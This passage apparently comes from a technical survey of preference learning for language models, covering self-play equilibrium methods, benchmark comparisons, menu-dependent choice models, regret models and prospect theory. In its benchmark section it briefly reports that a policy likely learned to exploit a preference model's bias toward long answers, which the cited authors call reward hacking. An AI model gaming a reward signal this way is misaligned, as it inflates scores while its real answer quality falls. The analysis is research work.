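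With $\tau=0.1$, a step size of 5 and a uniform starting model, INPO's update takes the running example to 30% A, 20% B and 50% C after eight rounds, and eventually settles at 28%, 20% and 52%. The last policy now converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game, where A's share is about twice what it would be without the penalty. A rival that always plays C would beat this policy 53.6% of the time.

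Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 moves the solution to 15%, 27% and 58%, very near the true equilibrium. But at a step size of 5, a penalty this weak no longer stops the circling, and the algorithm needs more, smaller steps. Whether the bias towards the starting model is a fault depends on how accurate the preference model is. Hu and colleagues value the bias because it limits how far a policy can exploit the preference model's errors. A policy at the exact equilibrium of a flawed model lacks this protection.

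Extragradient methods change the update itself. The policy circles because each update responds to the opponent's policy before the opponent updates too. An extragradient step makes a trial update, measures the win rates there, then returns to the starting policy and updates it using those win rates. In the example, the trial update gives A 0.44, B 0.19 and C 0.37. C has the highest win rate against that policy, so the real update from the even mixture gives A 0.35, B 0.17 and C 0.48. The policy moves towards C one round earlier. Near the equilibrium, the policy gets about 11% closer each round, whereas the ordinary update moves it 13% further away.

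Optimistic methods achieve much the same effect with less computation by reusing the win rates from the previous round. Chen and colleagues study one of these, optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), and compare its guarantees with those of other algorithms. "Inner training problem" in the table means that each round requires fitting a new target before the next can begin.

| Algorithm | Policy that converges | Rounds needed to halve the gap | Inner training problem in each round |
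|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | Four times as many | Yes |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) | Last | Four times as many | Yes |
| Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) | Average | Twice as many | Yes |
| Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) | Last | Twice as many | No |
| OMWU | Last | A fixed number more, after an initial phase | No |

The gap here is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds 50%. OMWU has the strongest result in the table, and it adds no bias because it uses no penalty. But the result requires an equilibrium that gives every response a nonzero probability. The running example has such an equilibrium. A language model almost certainly doesn't, because every response, even gibberish, would have to tie exactly with the equilibrium. The assumption would also fail in the running example if we added a single response that loses to A,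 B and C.

OMWU may also converge too slowly. Its proven rate shrinks with the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and that probability cannot exceed one divided by the number of responses. This is not a problem with three responses, but it is when the responses are all possible paragraphs. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds are probably loose, but the bounds would have to be very loose for OMWU to be fast enough here.

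Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial games with 10 or 100 responses. OMWU kept closing the gap in the small games, while the penalised algorithms stalled at a level set by the penalty. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because each round allowed only ten inner training steps, and they still took three to ten times as long as the simpler methods. The researchers lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

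Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues list among the recent equilibrium methods, replaces the single opponent with a group. If the policy is trained to maximise its average win rate against the group, the group is equivalent to one opponent that mixes its members' policies. A group drawn from earlier rounds would therefore resemble the running average of past policies, which circles much less than the latest policy.

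### What self-play does with a scalar reward

All of these algorithms can work with a preference model that cannot represent cyclic preferences. SPPO and GPO need only a win rate or preference score for each pair of responses, and a Bradley-Terry model provides both. The published comparisons run the same algorithm with a Bradley-Terry model and with GPM, which is more expressive, so readers can separate the effect of self-play from the effect of the preference model.

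GPO on Bradley-Terry scores turns out to be ordinary RLHF. The preference score is then $r(y)-r(y')$, so a response's average score against the policy is its own reward minus the policy's mean reward. The mean is the same for every response and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. After $T$ ideal updates,

$$\pi_T(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{\,\eta T\,r(y)}$$

This is the RLHF solution from the first section with $\beta=1/(\eta T)$, so each round only weakens the KL penalty. With SPPO the intermediate policies differ, but the response with the highest reward still has the highest win rate against every opponent, so the policy moves towards it without circling.

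Comparing a Bradley-Terry run with the starting model measures the benefit of more rounds of preference training on fresh answers. Only comparing a GPM run with a Bradley-Terry run gives evidence about whether dropping transitivity helps.

### Higher win rates, longer answers

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* makes both comparisons. The policy was an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the preference models had 2 or 8 billion. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0 against its own answers. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons won, and the length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The starting model scored 23.34% raw and 23.07% length-controlled. The table gives the results after three rounds, in percent.

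| Algorithm and preference model size | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 17 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 20 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 22 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 65 |

In all four settings, GPM produced a higher raw win rate, a lower length-controlled win rate and longer answers than the Bradley-Terry model. The paper highlights the raw win rates. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o mini as the judge, although the smallest length-controlled difference was 0.12 points. Changing the judge affected the win rates far more than changing the preference model did. For example, the length-controlled rate for SPPO with the 2B Bradley-Terry model rose from 40.01% to 66.81%.

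The length effect grew over training. GPM was ahead on the length-controlled measure in two of the four settings after one round and in none after two.

The paper suggests that GPM may reward answers for being thorough and addressing several aspects of a prompt, in which case a correction for length would hide some of the improvement. But results on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, give this idea little support. Policies trained with GPM scored lower than those trained with Bradley-Terry in three of the four settings. The policy with the longest answers, trained with GPO and the 8B GPM, scored 7.54, down from 8.03 before training. It had probably learned to exploit GPM's bias towards long answers.

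Another version of GPO divides each response's log-ratio by its length. After one round with the 2B models, the policies trained against GPM and Bradley-Terry had nearly equal length-controlled win rates, 45.55% and 45.51%, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The GPM policy's answers were still 8% longer, and its raw win rate was still higher.

Most of the improvement comes from repeated preference training, which also works with a scalar reward. Three rounds of training with a Bradley-Terry reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by 17 to 19 points, and switching to GPM reduced that gain by 1.4 to 4.5 points. It is less clear how much of the improvement needs self-play, because the comparison doesn't include a conventional RLHF run with the same reward model.

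The paper's claim that GPO "consistently outperforms SPPO" also overstates GPO's advantage. After three rounds with the 8B preference models, both of SPPO's win rates were higher than GPO's, whether the preference model was Bradley-Terry or GPM.

### A schedule for the ranking and the cycle

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison and added HRC, their combination of a scalar reward and a cyclic score. They also introduced Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), a version of SPPO that changes the balance between the two parts from round to round:

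$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{ranking}}+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{cyclic}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the paper's main setting, training starts with the ranking and gradually adds the cyclic part. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a network learns easy material before hard material. The schedule converges to the full score fast enough that the average policy provably still approaches the equilibrium of the full HRC game at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

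The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini judged AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, comparing the policy's answers with those of an early GPT-4. Each cell gives the result after three rounds with the 2B preference model, followed by the result for the 8B model.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
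|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| SPPO with Bradley-Terry | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| SPPO with GPM | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| SPPO with HRC | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| DSPPO with HRC | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The best win rate, 44.75%, is 4.7 points above Bradley-Terry under the same conditions. Length does not explain the gap, because the answers were only 3% longer. With the 8B preference model, the lead was 1.3 points. For a win rate near 45%, 805 prompts give a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparing two policies on the same prompts removes some of that noise, but Huang and colleagues give no error bars, and results could also vary between training runs.

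This time, GPM did slightly better than Bradley-Terry on the length-controlled measure, and its answers were only 6% and 2% longer. This fits the view that length caused most of its earlier deficit. Huang and colleagues interpret GPM's answer lengths as "reward hacking", but SPPO with their own HRC produced even longer answers.

A more accurate preference model did not produce a better policy. The 8B HRC scored over 13 points higher than the 2B version on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained against the 8B model scored almost 3 points lower on AlpacaEval.

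Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against a human annotator and two other models. The annotator agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs of answers, or 88%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, judging the policies from the 8B preference models, both ranked DSPPO with HRC first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry third. Huang and colleagues also used the 2B preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, which reached 52.20% with DSPPO and HRC and 48.79% with SPPO and Bradley-Terry. That test changed both the preference model and the schedule, so it doesn't show which one helped.

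The schedule makes it hard to credit the cyclic part for any of this. With $\lambda=1$, the cyclic score has zero weight in the first round, so the policy trains on a scalar reward alone. After that round, it was already ahead of SPPO with the full HRC score, by 0.6 points with the 2B model and 1.3 with the 8B one. In the third and last round, the cyclic part has about a quarter of the ranking's weight.

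Huang and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, using the 8B preference model. The weights below follow from their formula.

| $\lambda$ | Ranking weight in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Cyclic weight in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27 |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90 |
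| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15 |

Huang and colleagues read the table as support for learning the ranking first, but it also supports a simpler reading, that the cyclic part hardly matters for AlpacaEval. At $\lambda=2$ the cyclic part's sign is reversed throughout, so the policy learns to prefer the losing side of every cycle, yet its win rate is only half a point lower than with the constant schedule. At $\lambda=-2$ the ranking is reversed instead, yet the policy still improves on its starting score of 33.13%. A purely cyclic signal would be unlikely to produce that improvement, so HRC's vectors probably contain some of the ranking, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

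No run uses only HRC's scalar part for all three rounds. If such a run matched DSPPO, the improvement would come from a better scalar reward.

### Image generators

Hu and colleagues apply the same approach to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization, starts from INPO's update. A diffusion model's probability of producing a particular image is impractical to compute, so the method instead adds noise to a preferred and a rejected image and measures how well the network predicts that noise. Training improves the prediction for the preferred image relative to the rejected one, measured against both the original model and the model from the previous round.

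They trained two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between pairs of images. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier preference-based training for diffusion models.

Hu and colleagues replace INPO's fixed margin with a logistic loss on the difference between two log-ratios. Minimising that loss fits a Bradley-Terry model to the current round's pairs, so their claim that the method avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption is only partly right. In the running example, the first round would rank A first, C second and B third, as any scalar reward would.

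Later rounds can still respond to a cycle, because the pairs come from the latest policy. As A becomes more common, it appears in more comparisons, so the score of C, which beats A, rises in the next fit. At the equilibrium, every response wins half its comparisons against the policy, so the fit gives them all the same score and training stops, apart from the pull towards the original model. The equilibrium can therefore be a resting point for a sequence of Bradley-Terry fits, provided the source of the new labels can represent a cycle, which a scalar reward model cannot.

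## Models in which the choice depends on the menu

A pairwise preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't specify how people choose among three or more responses. Luce's rule, the usual extension to larger menus, assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding a response C does not change the odds of choosing A over B. Annotators who pick the best of four responses may violate this assumption.

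### How a third option can matter

Psychologists have found several regular violations of IIA. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, describe the three best known:

- The *attraction effect* occurs when an option becomes more popular because the menu also contains a worse version of it. A thorough answer might gain from appearing next to an equally long answer with an obvious mistake.
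- The *compromise effect* is a tendency to choose options in the middle, such as a medium-length answer shown between a short one and a long one.
- The *similarity effect* occurs when near-duplicates split their support, as similar candidates do in an election.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the similarity effect with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. Adding "feline" to the menu should leave "dog" at 50% and split the rest between "cat" and "feline", but a model that assumes IIA and gives all three words equal scores predicts a third for each.

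Everyone in this example keeps the same preferences when "feline" is added, so a random-utility model can explain their choices. In such a model, each chooser draws a score for every option and picks the highest, and the scores don't depend on the menu. Any mixture of people with fixed rankings is a random-utility model, so a violation of IIA in pooled data may only mean that annotators differ. The attraction effect is stronger evidence of menu dependence if adding D raises A's share, which can't happen under random utility. Anyone who picks A from a menu of A, B and D must score A above B, and so would also pick A from A and B alone.

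A menu effect also differs from a wording effect. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. They varied the story around the choice, for example by calling the purchase a treat or an ordinary replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a cue suggesting pleasure as after one suggesting practicality. But the two options stayed the same, so these results don't violate IIA. A scalar reward can represent them because it can give the same response different scores after different prompts.

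### A score that depends on the other options

The most general choice model gives each option $x$ a separate score $u(x\,|\,C)$ on every menu $C$. Luce's rule then turns the scores on that menu into probabilities. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, start from a way of splitting such a score into layers:

$$u(x\,|\,C)=v(x)+\sum_{y}v(x\,|\,\{y\})+\sum_{\{y,z\}}v(x\,|\,\{y,z\})+\dots$$

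The sums run over the other options on the menu. The first layer is the option's own appeal, the second is the effect of each other option separately, and the third is whatever extra effect two others have together. Keeping only the first layer gives Luce's model, which satisfies IIA. Keeping the first two gives the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). (Despite its name, it isn't a random-utility model in the sense used above, because its scores change with the menu.)

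With ten options, Luce's model has 9 free parameters, the CDM has 89 and the full model has 4,097. The CDM needs fewer than the full model because it assumes that the options' effects on each other's scores add up, so adding D to the menu must change A's score by the same amount whatever else is on it.

The first layer can be folded into the second, which leaves one number $u_{xz}$ for the effect of each option $z$ on each other option $x$:

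$$P(x\,|\,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z\in C,\,z\ne x}u_{xz}\big)}{\sum_{y\in C}\exp\big(\sum_{z\in C,\,z\ne y}u_{yz}\big)}$$

Take two responses, A and B, and a decoy D with these effects:

| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's score | – | 0 | 1 |
| On B's score | 0 | – | 0 |
| On D's score | −1 | −2 | – |

When only A and B are available, both score 0 and each gets half the choices. Adding D raises A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 0, while D scores −3. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1 and 0.05, so A gets 72% of the choices, B 27% and D 1%. Almost nobody chooses D, the decoy, yet adding it raises A's share from 50% to 72%, which cannot happen in a random-utility model.

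Storing a number for every ordered pair is impractical when there are many options. A low-rank CDM instead gives each option a target vector $\mathbf t$, which describes how other options affect it, and a context vector $\mathbf c$, which describes how it affects them. The effect of $z$ on $x$ is the inner product of $z$'s context vector and $x$'s target vector, $u_{xz}=\mathbf c_z\cdot\mathbf t_x$. Two coordinates are enough for the example. If A's target vector is $(1,0)$, B's is $(0,1)$ and D's context vector is $(1,0)$, then D adds 1 to A's score and nothing to B's. For 120 options, two-coordinate vectors need 480 numbers, while the full CDM has 14,279 free parameters.

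When the menu has only two options, the difference between their scores is

$$\mathbf t_x\cdot\mathbf c_y-\mathbf t_y\cdot\mathbf c_x$$

which is the formula of the General Preference Model with equal weights on its planes. A CDM can therefore represent preference cycles as well as menu effects. It could also work with responses it has never seen if a language model computed both vectors from each response's text.

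### Testing whether IIA holds

Luce's model is a special case of the CDM, so the CDM always fits the data at least as well. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-probabilities that the two fitted models give to the observed choices. If IIA holds and the dataset is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $n(n-2)$ degrees of freedom for $n$ options, one for each parameter that the CDM adds.

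Seshadri and colleagues first ran the test on simulated choices among six options. When IIA held, the test rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as a test at the 5% level should. A similar test based on the most general model rejected IIA far too often on small and medium datasets, because that model had too many parameters to estimate.

They then tested IIA on two surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 choices of how to get to a shopping centre. The test rejected IIA, with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. CDMs of every size also predicted held-out choices better than Luce's model and better than mixtures of several Luce models. The comparison with mixtures makes it less likely that differences between travellers fully explain the violations of IIA. However, each menu contained the transport available to that traveller, so people with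 different menus probably also differed in other ways, such as where they lived. Some of the menu effects in a fitted CDM could be due to those differences instead.

The CDM learns about particular options, while Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit learns about features such as price. If $\mathbf x_i$ lists option $i$'s features and $\bar{\mathbf x}_C$ is the average over the menu, then

$$P(i\,|\,C)\ \propto\ \exp\big((\boldsymbol\theta+A\bar{\mathbf x}_C)\cdot\mathbf x_i\big)$$

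The vector $\boldsymbol\theta$ holds the basic weight of each feature, and the matrix $A$ describes how the menu's average features change those weights. For example, an entry of $A$ can represent people caring less about price when the hotels on the menu have more stars on average. If $A$ is zero, the model reduces to Luce's with a score linear in the features.

Tomlinson and Benson compared the two models on 20 datasets. The test favoured the context model on 17 of them, including all 13 datasets of people forming connections in online and communication networks. These are the other seven:

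| Dataset | Options per menu | Context model significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | Up to 38 | Yes |
| Sushi | 10 | Yes |
| Alternative-fuel cars | Up to 6 | Yes |
| Shapes of US electoral districts, 6 features | 2 | Yes |
| The same districts, 27 features | 2 | No |
| Two surveys about cars | 2 | No |

In a large dataset, even a very small effect can be significant. For the 276,593 hotel bookings, the context model reduced the loss by only 0.2%. For the alternative-fuel cars, it reduced the loss by 9% and also ranked the chosen car noticeably higher in held-out data.

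The sushi result is weaker. Respondents saw random selections of sushi, which rules out the problem with the travel menus, but the context model predicted held-out choices no better than Luce's model did. When Tomlinson and Benson allowed for groups with different tastes in both models, the sushi data no longer gave significant evidence of context effects, though the network, hotel and alternative-fuel car data still did. They caution that their findings are correlations and that the test assumes choices are independent, which may not be true of real data.

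None of these datasets contains chatbot responses, so they make menu effects among annotators plausible but don't measure them.

### How near-duplicates can reverse a learned reward

Assuming IIA can cause harm in a mixed population even if no individual's choices depend on the menu. Xu and colleagues show this with an example in which 60% of annotators like only one kind of response, 40% like only the other, and all are indifferent between responses of the same kind.

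Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and every menu contains two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The larger group splits evenly between its two options, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Luce's rule matches these shares only if the third response's reward is $\log(4/3)\approx 0.29$ higher than each of the others. Training then favours the kind that most people don't want. If every menu had contained one response of each kind, the first would have been chosen 60% of the time and received the higher reward.

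More generally, suppose a menu contains both kinds. If they had equal rewards, Luce's rule would predict that each is chosen in proportion to the places it occupies on the menu. The reward model therefore ranks a kind lower when annotators choose it less often than that. Xu and colleagues calculate the popular kind's average share of places on mixed menus of $k$ responses as

$$F=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}$$

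where $\zeta$ is how often the starting model produces that kind. In their simulations $\zeta$ was 0.8. With four responses per menu, $F$ is 66%, which is more than the 60% of annotators who prefer the popular kind, so the reward model gets the order wrong. With two responses, $F$ is always 50%, because a mixed pair contains one of each. Standard reward modelling on pairs therefore gets the order right whenever a majority prefers one kind, however often the starting model produces it.

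In the simulations, ordinary RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked on pairs but produced almost only the less popular kind when menus were larger. DPO aims at the same policy as RLHF but trains it on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Two other algorithms could fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make the policy reflect the range of opinion, and it treats the log-probability of a response as its reward. In the example, it makes each popular response 1.5 times as likely as each response of the other kind. With ten responses of each kind, the popular kind gets 60% of the probability, as intended. But with ten popular responses and 100 of the other kind, the popular share falls to $15/115$, or 13%. Sequence likelihood calibration, which is meant to make the preferred response more probable by a set margin, has the same problem. Xu and colleagues suggest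 that both methods would favour long answers, since a longer message can usually be phrased in more ways. They didn't test this on language models.

One test of reward modelling on real text used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, instructed to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. It chose one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the menu contained one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

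The team trained a reward model on 800 menus of each format. When trained on pairs, the model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When trained on menus of four, it did worse than random guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. This follows from the formula, because GPT-4's answers filled 75% of the places in the menus but were chosen only 70% of the time.

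The demonstration used one question, simulated annotators and deliberately unbalanced menus, though Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. Unbalanced menus could easily arise in practice, because a language model asked for four answers may well produce three that are nearly the same.

They suggest converting each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this might have other flaws. This conversion would not have solved the problem in their own experiment. Each choice of GPT-3.5's answer would count as three wins over GPT-4's answers, while each choice of a GPT-4 answer would count as only one loss for GPT-3.5. Each menu would therefore yield an average of $1.6$ comparisons between the two models, and GPT-3.5 would win $0.9$ of them, or 56%, even though the annotator chose its answer only 30% of the time.

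Full rankings avoid this. If annotators who want informative answers rank GPT-4's three answers above GPT-3.5's one, and those who want concise answers do the opposite, each ranking gives three comparisons between the models, and GPT-4 wins 70% of all such comparisons. Splitting complete rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT does, is therefore safer than recording only the favourite from a large menu.

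### Why pairs cannot reveal menu effects

Most preference datasets avoid the problem of menu effects because they contain only pairs of responses. For the same reason, they can't show whether adding a third response would change which of the two people prefer.

In the decoy example, the three models below all predict that A and B tie and that each beats D 88% of the time, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the models.

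| Model | Effect of D on A | Effect of D on B | Effect of A on D | Effect of B on D | A's share when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy helps A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 72% |
| Luce's model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| Decoy helps B | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 27% |

A Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 0, 0 and −2 fits these pairs perfectly, so a developer could not tell that anything was missing, even with unlimited pairwise data.

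Choices from a pair depend only on the difference between $u_{xz}$ and $u_{zx}$, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing in the pair but can change the result on a larger menu. A fitting procedure can still produce a prediction by favoring small parameters, which in this case would give A a 49% share. That prediction comes from the procedure's default, since the data would fit 72% or 27% equally well.

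Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size, such as only triples, cannot determine the CDM's parameters. A CDM still predicted held-out choices better than Luce's model in a dataset of 3,355 triples of nature photographs, where people picked the photograph least like the other two. However, its parameter values depended on a fitting procedure that favored small values. To measure menu effects in a reward dataset, developers would have to show annotators the same responses in menus of different sizes.

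The linear context logit seems to escape this limit, since it found a significant effect in the district shapes, which people compared only in pairs. But what the test rejected there was a score that is linear in the features. Write $A$ as the sum of a symmetric matrix $S$ and a skew-symmetric matrix $K$. For a pair, the preference score is then

$$\Big(\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf x_i+\tfrac12\mathbf x_i^{\top}S\mathbf x_i\Big)-\Big(\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf x_j+\tfrac12\mathbf x_j^{\top}S\mathbf x_j\Big)+\mathbf x_i^{\top}K\mathbf x_j$$

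The first two terms are the difference between two scalar rewards that are nonlinear in the features, and the last term can represent a preference cycle. Either the nonlinearity or the cycle could explain the district result without any menu effect.

Even an accurate estimate of how the menu affects choices wouldn't settle what to train a chatbot for. A chatbot usually shows one response, and a menu-dependent score doesn't determine which response is best until someone chooses the menu. If annotators preferred a response only because it appeared beside a decoy, a developer would probably want to remove the decoy's influence from the reward rather than teach the policy to exploit it. The developer could use a menu-dependent model to clean the data and still train the policy on a scalar reward.

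### Judging behaviour against the best available course

Preferences can also depend on alternatives in a different way when annotators compare sequences of actions. Annotators may judge each sequence against what could have been done, including actions that neither sequence contains. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues study this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid.

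The standard assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made, is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of its rewards. The regret model assumes instead that they prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. For a clip that visits states $s_t$ and takes actions $a_t$, the regret is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

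Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward expected from that state under optimal behaviour, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total reward expected if the vehicle first takes action $a_t$ and then behaves optimally. In both models, a logistic function turns the difference between the two clips into a probability.

Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. One clip shows three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. The other shows three moves away from it that collect two coins, for a partial return of −1. The partial-return model predicts that people prefer the second clip 88% of the time. The regret model predicts that they prefer the first clip 98% of the time. The first clip has zero regret because the vehicle can still finish with 45 points. The second has a regret of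 4 because it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, with a best possible total of 41.

The regret model is consistent with IIA, because the best available course depends on the grid and the rewards, and showing a third clip would not change it. Each clip still has a single number, its regret, calculated from an ordinary scalar reward for each step. The regret model changes how a learner infers the reward from people's choices, but the reward remains scalar, as it does under partial return. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did.

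### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to express preferences in the way the learner assumes they do. They taught participants what each move and object on the grid was worth, so the true reward was known, and then compared various interventions with a control group. The table shows whether the interventions moved choices significantly towards the intended model.

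| Intervention | Participants per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it on one task and testing on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

To encourage judgements by partial return, the team asked participants which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage judgements by regret, the team asked which path reflected "better decision-making". The control group was asked which path they preferred. When the team tried different questions on a grid where some moves had random results, neither question significantly shifted judgements towards its intended model, and one significantly shifted them towards the other model.

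When people's choices agreed more closely with a preference model, the reward learned from them was not always better. After people learned to calculate partial return, the reward fitted to their choices led to good behaviour less often than the reward fitted to the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model, which leaves the reward poorly determined. Most other interventions improved the learned reward, though the team judged this from graphs, not statistical tests.

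The significance tests compare individual choices, and each participant made dozens. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so with nine or ten people per group, the evidence is weaker than it would appear from the p-values. The first intervention had more participants, but it requires knowing the true reward, which preference learning is supposed to find.

It is also hard to know whether such training would preserve people's values outside the laboratory. In the experiments, the researchers assigned the rewards, so they could check the results against them. They can't do this with real preferences, so an instruction meant to change how annotators report their values could change what they count as good without anyone noticing.

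For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the choice between partial return and regret makes almost no difference. Both responses have the same best achievable reward $V^*$, so it cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, leaving the ordinary difference of scalar rewards. The choice matters more for language models that work through many steps, where an annotator might prefer either a lucky result or a sound decision.

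## Models that weigh risk non-linearly

An annotator judging a robot's shortcut through a crowd must weigh the time it saves against the chance of hitting someone. Maximising expected reward treats probabilities linearly, so doubling the chance of a collision doubles the expected penalty for it. The independence axiom requires this linearity, and people's choices between gambles often violate it. Equilibrium policies also break independence, because a response's value depends on what it is compared with. The models in this section break it by changing how much weight each probability gets.

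### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later used this version:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 |

Many people take the safer option in Choice 1 and the riskier one in Choice 2. Both options in Choice 1 include a 66% chance of 2,400, which Choice 2 replaces with a 66% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, a part shared by both options cannot affect which one a person prefers.

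Setting the utility of nothing to 0 makes the conflict explicit. Taking the certain 2,400 implies

$$u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.66\,u(2400),\quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)$$

Preferring the 33% chance in Choice 2 implies the reverse inequality. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, so ordinary risk aversion, modeled as a curved utility function, cannot explain these choices.

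### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, which they revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, restate its formulas and usual parameters. People judge an outcome $o$ as a gain or loss from a reference point $r$, such as what they have now:

$$v(o)=\begin{cases}(o-r)^{0.88}&\text{if }o\ge r\\-2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88}&\text{if }o<r\end{cases}$$

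The exponent makes each extra unit matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion by making a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain.

A weighting function then distorts the probabilities:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small probabilities count for more than their size and large ones for less. CPT applies this function to cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Because of this construction, a person never prefers a gamble that is worse in every respect.

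A gamble from *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) shows how the parts combine. The table uses the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 100 | 20% | 0.26 | 57.5 | 15.0 |
| Win 50 | 60% | 0.35 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| Lose 100 | 20% | 0.26 | −129.5 | −33.3 |

The total is about −7, so the person refuses a gamble that pays 30 on average. With the true probabilities in place of the weights, the total would be +4.4, so loss aversion alone would not make this person refuse.

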